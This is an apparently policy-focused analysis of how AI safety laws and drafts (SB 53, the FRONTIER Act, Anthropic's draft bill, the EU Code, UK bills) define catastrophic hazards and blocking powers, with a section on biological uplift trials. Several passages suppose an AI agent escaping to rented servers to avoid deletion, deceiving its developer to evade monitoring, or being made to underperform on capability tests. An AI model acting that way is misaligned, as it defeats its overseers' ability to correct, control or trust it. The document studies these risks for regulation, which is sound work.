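| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No number | Developers that sign it and have models with systemic risk | None of its own, but the Commission can restrict or recall models under the AI Act | Yes. Developers must look for other systemic risks. |
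| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Help with CBRN or cyber weapons that is not publicly available; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Same figures as California's | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Suspend development, deployment or internal use | No |

### How loss of control entered the lists

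California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm above the law's threshold by doing something on the law's list. The list includes evading the control of the model's developer or user, which has no equivalent in the Senate's 2024 list.

New York moved in the same direction, but its law became weaker in another respect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not list evasion of control as a critical harm. It would also have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's, which lengthened the list of harms but removed the ban on deployment. Counting the hazards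 in a law can therefore give the wrong idea of how strict it is.

Loss of control now commonly appears on these lists. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, all the American bills cover CBRN risks, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with minimal human control, and most also cover loss of control. Critics who say short lists omit loss of control are right about the Senate's 2024 proposals but not about most of the texts now in force or under debate.

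They have a better argument about what the entry achieves. Suppose an agent copies itself to rented servers and stays there for three months while its developer tries to delete it. It has evaded control but hurt nobody. Under California's definition, this is a catastrophic risk only if the agent might well go on to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened, so a regulator can use the escape as evidence of that risk. But the regulator still has to predict what the agent would do next, and the developer can reply that three months without harm suggest it would cause none.

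Incident-reporting rules can cover such a case more easily, and drafters have changed them quickly. California and New York require companies to report a loss of control only if it causes actual harm. In June 2026 the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act dropped that condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which the state laws cover. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, also requires no harm for a loss of control to be reportable. It restores deception as a reportable incident if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report the agent on the rented servers within 72 hours.

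*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and complained that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Setting a lower bar for reports than for orders to stop seems reasonable in principle, because a report takes a company a few days' work, while an order could cost it a year's revenue. But the bill never defines "loss of control". An agent that leaves its test environment for ten minutes, reads one web page and stops might or might not count, and the company would make the first judgement.

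The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a fuller definition of loss of control. Under the Code, people lose control when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code names possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. It doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. The agent on the rented servers would meet this definition on the first day, whatever it did there.

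### Manipulation and the duty to look further

The Code's fourth specified risk, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart on the American lists. It concerns models that distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that persuaded two million voters of a false story about a candidate could qualify without injuring anyone or damaging any property. SB 53 would not cover the same model, because its list omits persuasion and changing an election result does not count as property damage.

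Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. This catch-all clause differs from the invented one earlier, "or that poses any other danger of similar gravity", which let the agency name the new danger. Under the Code, the developer has to search for it first, and the AI Office can then dispute the result. Developers are best placed to search because they know the most about their own models, but they also have the most to lose from finding something.

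American drafters have tried a catch-all too. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, listed CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by AI acting autonomously, and added other grave harms of comparable severity. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, so opponents could object to much besides the catch-all. SB 53, a year later, has no such clause. A new kind of catastrophe would fall outside its definition until legislators changed it, even if it were as severe as a biological attack.

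### What the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest of these texts to the proposal at issue, since it joins a short hazard list to a federal power to stop a model. Its exact wording decides a surprising number of cases:

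- A model gives a group help that it could not have found publicly, the group releases a pathogen, and 60 people become seriously ill. This counts, because more than 50 people suffered serious injury in one incident.
- The group releases the pathogen in five cities over a year and injures 20 people each time. The total is 100, but a developer could argue that these were five incidents. The June draft had no single-incident condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, so it would have avoided this argument.
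- Criminals use a model to defraud pensioners of $2 billion. This does not count if people direct the fraud, because theft is on the list only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.
- An AI trading system crashes the stock market. This does not count either, since the bill excludes a fall in the value of shares from its definition of property damage.

The bill has another gap. It covers weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and it separately excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). If a downloadable model already gives good advice on making a nerve agent, a company that wants to release a second model giving the same advice can't rely on the exclusion, because the existing source is itself a foundation model. But the company could argue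 that the advice is now publicly available and therefore falls outside the bill's list. If a court agreed, the release of the first model would make it partly legal to release the second. S. 5616 dealt with this better, since its baseline was what a person could do without any covered model.

The FRONTIER Act also allows the official in charge, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not to lower them, so the official can only narrow the Act's coverage. The Act requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances allow a company to train an equally capable model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, it would be outside the Act, and only Congress could bring it in.

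Everyday supervision depends on a balancing test. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private evaluator, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two equally dangerous models could therefore get different results. If each has a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss from each is $5 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $100 billion would pass and one with expected benefits of $1 billion would fail.

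That result is a judgement about how much danger the public should accept in return for benefits that mostly go to other people, though an economist might defend it. Tucker's criteria would leave that judgement to elected politicians. Under the bill, a private organisation would make it, and could be sued over a disaster only if it had engaged in wilful misconduct. So a short list does not by itself prevent unelected people from making large value judgements. Congress could do more to prevent this by deciding how much risk is acceptable for each hazard on the list.

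The commerce secretary has the power to stop a model and must consult the under secretary, but does not need that official's agreement. On a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary may issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. After a hearing, if the developer asks for one, the secretary may issue a final order for 90 days and renew it with a new finding each time. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

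Much depends on the word "imminent", which is also central to the dispute over Anthropic's draft bill. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The adjectives describe the risk, not the disaster, so a secretary could argue that any model on sale today presents a risk now if it has a material chance of helping a terrorist next year. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. Courts might take some time to settle this, because they generally could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one.

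The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would guard against improvised restrictions like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Officials could still avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as the nationality of a model's users. But the attempt to close off other routes makes the FRONTIER Act attractive to people who fear arbitrary power. They would lose that benefit if Congress lengthened the hazard list but left officials free to use other laws.

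A month after the bill was introduced, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models in response to the Hugging Face break-in, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Evasion of control was already on the bill's list of hazards. But the July text had no standard for the test environments from which agents might escape, and a developer would largely write its own rules and choose its own risk thresholds. An official can use the list to decide when to act in an emergency, but it contains no guidance for engineers on building a secure sandbox (a closed environment for testing software).

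Such a standard may be hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that another proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control. A containment rule could partly avoid this problem by setting requirements that inspectors can check, such as no internet connection during certain tests, instead of requiring anyone to estimate how likely an escape is.

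### Beyond the list: limits on the pace of capabilities

By December 2026 the debate in Congress had moved towards broader powers. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer blocks stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although he and Trahan are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the act the least prescriptive of the three current bills, since it has no binding federal safety standards. Targeted News Service reported that Senator Schiff was introducing the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Its approval requirement would keep a model off the market if an overworked regulator did nothing, whereas S. 5616 would have let the model through unless the office acted to stop it.

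The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A company whose agent broke into a stranger's computers could face a claim even if the break-in was not catastrophic.

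In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft therefore has a strict test for sudden intervention and wider powers for routine supervision. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months, which they consider far too long given how fast AI is developing.

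Its most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing its models. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development, and they describe the draft as the first bill to address this problem directly.

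No hazard list gives a regulator this power. A list has officials ask whether a particular model could do a particular terrible thing, while a growth limit would let them slow a company down before any of its models had failed a test. The argument for a growth limit is that testing takes time. If evaluators need three months to examine a model and a company's AI systems produce a much stronger successor every month, the evaluators will always be examining an obsolete model, and even an excellent list will be of little use.

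CAISI would have to choose what to limit, and both options in the draft have problems. A limit on inputs is easier to check, but it would not account for better training methods. If CAISI let a company double its training computing power each year, and better methods tripled what the company got from each unit, its effective computing power would still grow sixfold. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly. For example, CAISI could allow a new model to gain no more than 10 percentage points over its predecessor on a set of research tasks. But a company cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so it would have to pause training at intervals to test the model. A company that wanted to pass could also try to make the model do badly on the tasks.

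A pace limit also raises the question of who should decide, since it involves the large choices that led automated AI research to fail several of Tucker's criteria. The draft's supporters can reply that if CAISI lacks this power, the companies, which are also unelected, will set the pace themselves. As a compromise, CAISI could recommend a limit and Congress could vote on it within a fixed period. Elected politicians would then make the most political decision in the bill, though this would not help if Congress failed to vote.

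### A narrow bill or a set of principles for Britain

The debate in Britain is more about whether to have a list of hazards than about what to put on it. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute argued for a bill confined to the safety of the most capable models, on the assumption that existing regulators would deal with other harms. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would create an AI Authority guided by broad principles, including safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. These principles would apply to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

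A narrow bill would leave a recruitment tool that marks down older applicants to existing equality and data protection law. Under Holmes's bill, the tool would clearly raise a question of fairness, and the Authority would have to make sure that the relevant regulators took account of it. Holmes's principle of safety would also cover a frontier model that helped people make nerve agents, but the Authority would mainly coordinate other regulators, find gaps in their powers and accredit auditors, with no specific power to stop the model's release.

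Supporters of principles can argue that principles age better than lists. The principle of "safety" covered escaping agents before anybody had seen one, whereas the American senators left them off their list in 2024 and would have needed a new law to add them. Loss of control also went quickly from being absent to being included almost universally, which supports the argument. But a principle that covers everything gives an official little guidance on what to do first. Tucker's complaint about Ofcom's vague duty would apply at least as strongly to Holmes's AI Authority.

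The narrow bill is also less definite than it sounds. The Tony Blair Institute would leave thresholds to officials, so Parliament might name biological weapons without deciding how much AI help in making them is too much. That threshold could matter more than the list. But Parliament would have chosen the danger, and MPs could ask the regulator to defend its threshold. Under a principles-based law, MPs would first have to agree on what the regulator was trying to achieve.

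Holmes's bill would have the AI Authority look for gaps in other regulators' powers, which would be useful even to a government that preferred a narrow bill. The search would show ministers which harms outside a short list no regulator was equipped to handle.

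## A case study: the 2026 dispute over blocking models only for imminent listed risks

When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, the company's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks, until 1 July.

Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on the dispute, imagines a country with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration, whose officials boast that they don't license medicines. A company there announces a cancer drug that is lethal at slightly more than the effective dose. To keep the drug off the market, an official would have to use a power from an unrelated law, much as the Commerce Department did.

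Anthropic responded to the order by saying that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. The free-market policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer were harsher. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they argued that unexplained use of export controls would make companies delay new models, and compared the power to a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab. Companies can't prepare for an unpublished test by spending more on safeguards, as they could for a strict test with published criteria.

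The order's one advantage over a careful statute was speed. If Fable 5 had been days away from helping someone release a pathogen, a fast decision would have mattered more than a published standard. But the government still has not published its rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October it was still unclear which models the government's testing framework covered, or whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

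### What Anthropic proposed in June

An analysis from Fudan University points out that the order came shortly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI policy. Amodei argued that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Alongside the essay, Anthropic released a detailed proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. It includes the last because it could accelerate or amplify the other three. The proposed duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

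The framework leaves open how a government should block a dangerous model, but its main option is an agency that reviews companies' reports and looks for four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified, or had too much of an interest in the result.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
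- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe in a listed category, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Most of these violations are procedural, which makes them much easier to prove than a future disaster. If a developer gave its evaluator two days with a model and refused to answer questions, the agency could delay the next release without estimating anyone's chance of making a weapon.

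Anthropic added a menu of safeguards against overreach. Under "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk. This would prevent officials from inventing a danger, but also from acting on a real one that the evaluator had missed. If intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group had found a way around a model's safeguards, but every report on the model was complete and reassuring, the agency would have no violation to act on.

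Another option was court enforcement, which would require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. In an emergency, the law could allow a temporary measure that lapsed unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could adopt or leave out any of these safeguards.

### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company confirmed that it was doing so, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported. It also described the bill as representing the framework's proposals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Yet the power to block a model is much narrower in the bill than in the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out three conditions,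 all of which the government would have to meet:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. They could take payment from the company they were examining, as long as it did not depend on the result.

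Court enforcement was optional in June but had become the only route by October. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim points out. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause to the developer, users and the public.

The draft takes its figures from California's SB 53 but applies a different test. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk, while the draft's blocking power requires one that is foreseeable and *imminent*. A material risk is one large enough to matter, whenever it might arrive, so requiring imminence instead excludes a great many dangerous models from the blocking power.

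Automated AI research is not among the grounds for blocking a model. Hashim says the draft does have ways of handling both automated research and containment failures, and counts these as improvements on the FRONTIER Act. But under the reported conditions, the department could not block a model merely because it was designing its own successors at great speed. It would have to show that an escape, a cyberattack or a biological attack was imminent.

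Tucker's criteria offer some support for this arrangement, since they favour inspecting automated research over giving an unelected official the power to stop it. The arrangement fits less well with Anthropic's reason for listing the hazard. If automated research speeds up the other dangers, it also shortens the time between the first warning sign and the harm, so a regulator that must wait until harm is imminent may have almost no time to act.

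### One dangerous model, step by step

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in ten days. An independent evaluator finds that the model triples the share of novices who can complete the main laboratory steps for making a dangerous virus, and that a user can get around its safeguards in an afternoon. The evaluator estimates a 2% chance per year that somebody will use the model to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under the draft bill, the case would go roughly as follows:

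1. The evaluator decides whether the risk is imminent. A 2% annual chance is about 1 in 18,000 on any given day, so an honest evaluator could conclude that it isn't, and then the 72-hour duty would not apply. If the evaluator concludes that it is, the department may not hear until day three.
2. The department prepares its own case. It can't simply forward the evaluator's report and rely on the evaluator's reputation, because the court defers to neither of them. A new trial with human volunteers could take months, and the department has a week.
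3. The department petitions the court. It can easily show that the risk is foreseeable, since the evaluator has already put it in writing, and that it involves a biological weapon and more than 50 people. The developer replies that nobody is known to be planning an attack, so nothing is imminent.
4. The judge considers the harm of an order. The developer shows that it would lose $30 million a day, and several hospitals testify that they need the model for research.
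5. If the judge refuses the order, or has not ruled by day ten, the developer can release the model. If it does so as a download, a later order can't recall the copies.

The department would probably lose at step 3, yet if an attack would kill 10,000 people, a 2% annual chance amounts to 200 expected deaths a year. The department could go to court with some confidence over a model that has a 90% chance of enabling an attack tomorrow that seriously injures 60 people, although the expected harm, 54 serious injuries, is much smaller than that from the virus model.

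Under the framework, by contrast, the evaluator's finding that the virus model posed a significant risk would itself be a violation, and the agency could seek a ban without showing that an attack was close. Until release day, the developer could use the words "as deployed" to contest the violation, but legislators could fix that with a small change in wording.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

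Another objection concerned how courts would weigh harm. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that under the draft a court must consider the damage from blocking a model but need not consider the damage from failing to block one. Anthropic could answer that a judge would already have the danger in mind, having just found it imminent and catastrophic. But then it is hard to see what good the requirement does, since its main effect would be to help a developer keep selling a model that a judge had found was about to cause a disaster.

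Another objection is that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Anthropic had foreseen the problem in June, when it suggested in its framework that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Because the draft would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim called this rigidity indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might fully automate its own improvement within a year.

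Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, objected that no publicly disclosed AI incident had met the draft's threshold. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a power reserved for catastrophes should go unused until one is near, and a government would hope to use it before anyone died. Still, officials and judges would have no past case to guide them when they first applied the test.

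Anthropic's fullest reply came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of it. Cimino said the draft turned the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said it was meant to let the department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and thought it was probably time to revisit the thresholds. But the only firm promise to revise the text concerned preemption.

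Cimino compared the blocking power to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison, arguing that a workplace accident, however terrible, does not threaten permanent loss of control over the future. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that even the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer is notified.

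That law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, also has a better definition of imminence. It covers a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. Under a similar definition for AI, if ordinary action against a model took six months, a disaster likely within four would count as imminent. This would give the department much more time, but it might still not cover the virus model, because few people would "expect" an event with a 2% chance. To cover that model, Congress would have to set an acceptable level of risk and allow models above it to be blocked.

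Amodei later replied to Calvin in person. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he conceded that the draft "could have been handled better" but defended Anthropic's record of accepting commercial losses for safety. The company's influence in Congress may be limited in any case. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by 1 December he was again publicly asking for federal rules on all frontier developers, and that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

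### Whether tight triggers prevent political abuse

The best argument for the draft is that officials could misuse a power to block models that was easier to use. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Huxiu traces the clause excluding other agencies to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which treated Anthropic as a security risk after it resisted the use of its Claude models for surveillance and lethal weapons. An official with an easy power to block models might be able to pressure a company without using it, for example by hinting that a model's review would go faster if the company dropped a lawsuit. There would then be no order for a court to review. Mowshowitz also takes such threats seriously, although he thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests first.

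Some of the draft's restrictions protect against this kind of abuse better than others. Requiring officials to persuade a judge helps a good deal, because an official without evidence can't make a convincing threat. Anthropic's June proposal to hold equally capable models to the same standards would also help, since a company could point to a rival's model that had passed. The imminence test adds much less, because a vindictive official with no evidence would lose in court even if the law required only a significant risk. The test would also block an honest official who had good evidence of a disaster next year and would otherwise win.

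A temporary order that expires unless a judge confirms it, as in the framework's emergency option, would address both worries reasonably well. Suppose the order lasts 14 days and costs the developer $30 million a day, or $420 million in total. If the feared disaster would cost $50 billion, the order is worth that cost whenever it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.84 percentage points. An official could still abuse the power for two weeks at a time, so Congress might require a judge's permission for any second order against the same model.

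Cimino also wrote in his reply that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with a clause barring every other agency from suspending a model. If export controls remain available, the draft would not prevent a repeat of June. It might even encourage one, because officials who could not prove imminence in court would have reason to use the less demanding power. If the clause does rule out export controls, the federal government would have no power to stop the virus model. Congress could avoid both results by making the new power exclusive and practical to use.

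### What American courts require

The US Constitution probably does not require Congress to limit an AI regulator to a narrow list. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this rule is lenient in practice. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down legislation only twice, both times in 1935, and has since upheld instructions as loose as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest".

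In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that the test is whether a law makes clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, among others. Telecoms companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission adjusts every quarter, and the challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount. The Court ruled by six votes to three that the law passed the test, because Congress had described the services to be supported and told the Commission to raise a "sufficient" sum, which set both a minimum and a maximum.

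On that reasoning, a law that let an agency block any model posing "an unreasonable risk of mass casualties" would very probably be upheld, even if it named no specific hazards. The law that lets the Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals already uses the phrase "unreasonable risk." A power to forbid any model that the agency "considers dangerous" would be more vulnerable to challenge, because only the agency's opinion would limit it, and the Court expects more guidance when a power is broad. The three dissenters in 2025 wanted a stricter test, so a list would also offer some protection if the Court's majority changed.

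The challengers in *Consumers' Research* also objected that a private company helps run the fund and calculates how much money it needs, which they called an unlawful grant of public power. The Court upheld the arrangement because the Commission kept the final decision. An AI law that made a private evaluator's findings binding would therefore be legally riskier than one that used them as evidence. Anthropic's draft avoids this risk because the department makes the case and a judge decides it.

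The major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to be explicit about questions of major significance, is a more serious obstacle to a vague mandate. The Supreme Court applied it by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The year before, the Court had blocked a pandemic ban on evictions. Health officials had based the ban on a law that let them order inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and similar steps, along with "other measures" they judged necessary. The Court read that phrase in light of the examples before it and found that an eviction ban was too different.

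The same thing could happen to an AI regulator with a list and a catch-all clause. If the law covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and "other grave dangers", a court might decide that a market crash caused by trading agents was too unlike the named hazards to count. The catch-all would then cover less than it would have without the list. Drafters who want the broader meaning should state that the examples do not limit the general words.

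*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes. If a law allows action against "imminent" risks and says no more, a court will therefore decide how soon is imminent. Under the ruling, Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term by regulation. The court then checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

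*Loper Bright* concerned legal questions. Courts have traditionally given considerable deference to expert agencies' scientific predictions, as the Supreme Court did for nuclear regulators in 1983. Anthropic's draft goes well beyond what *Loper Bright* requires because it tells judges to decide *every* question without deference. A judge with no scientific training could reject the department's estimate of a model's biological uplift just because the developer's estimate seemed more persuasive.

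*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns who can dismiss a regulator. In March 2025, President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without alleging misconduct, despite a 1935 precedent that let Congress protect commissioners from such dismissals. That September, the Supreme Court allowed the removal to take effect while it considered the case. A final ruling for the president would largely rule out the insulated regulator Tucker has in mind, however short its list, because Congress could not protect the people who enforce the law. Either ruling would change little for the bills now before Congress, which give the power to the Commerce Department, whose head the president can already dismiss at will.

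The Constitution therefore doesn't require a narrow list. Naming hazards lowers the risk of losing in court, mainly because it helps show that Congress knew what power it was granting, and a list of ten hazards would show this about as well as a list of three. It matters more that the law explicitly allows the regulator to prohibit a model's release and specifies who defines the terms on which that power depends. A bill that named only biological weapons could still fail in court if it told an agency to "address" the danger without stating that officials could take a product off the market.

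## Controlled trials: how well biological and cyber capability can be measured

The case for a short list assumes that a regulator can measure biological and cyber capability well enough to give legislators the monitorable goal that Tucker demands. The evaluator in the virus example already knew that the model tripled the share of novices who could complete the main laboratory steps. Getting such a figure requires a controlled trial with human volunteers, and nobody had published a large one on hands-on laboratory work before 2026. Biological measurements so far have been slow and imprecise. Cyber tests are much faster, but they don't distinguish the skills of a good attacker from those of a good security engineer.

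### How an uplift trial works

A trial of biological uplift resembles a drug trial. The organisers recruit people with little laboratory experience and assign them at random to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If people chose their own group, those who chose AI might also be more diligent, and nobody could tell whether AI or diligence had improved their results. The internet-only group is the baseline because a novice without AI can still read papers and watch videos.

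No ethics board would let volunteers make a dangerous virus, so the organisers choose a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Graders should not know which group a sample came from. The organisers should also publish their main measure in advance so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with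 the safety filters switched off. The organisers blocked chatbots and search engines' AI summaries for the internet group.

Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering novices' success rate from 6.6% to under 2%, and also with AI raising it to about 17%.

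AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people learned to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the main one, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had planned.

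### How many people a trial needs

The organisers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because the actual rates were near 6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Suppose legislators want to know whether a model raises novices' success from 5% to 10%. They will accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is:

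n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power, while 0.075 is the average of the two success rates. The square roots reflect how much the results vary by luck. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, small gaps are very expensive to detect:

| Rise in success | People in each group |
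|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 76 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 |
| 5% to 6% | about 8,160 |

Active Site's trial was therefore about the right size to detect a fourfold rise from a low base. It would have needed 870 people to detect a doubling. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and whose researcher helped to run it. At the same cost per person, a trial with 870 people would cost about $10.8 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because most of the cost is fixed. Either sum is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Finding and supervising 870 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks would be harder than paying for the trial.

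Whether a legal trigger blocks a model can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law sets the limit at a doubling of novices' success. If the regulator may block a model only when a trial demonstrates a doubling, the models in Active Site's trial can be sold. If the developer may release a model only when a trial rules out a doubling, they can't be, because the interval extends to 2.62. If the limit were a tripling, the models would pass under either rule.

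The burden of proof also affects how companies design their trials. If a model is legal until someone demonstrates uplift, its developer has an incentive to test 20 people and report no significant difference, whereas a developer who must rule out a doubling has a reason to recruit hundreds. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government, so a weak trial would help the developer. Drafters who want to keep it on the government could at least specify a minimum group size.

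### Why written tests gave a different answer

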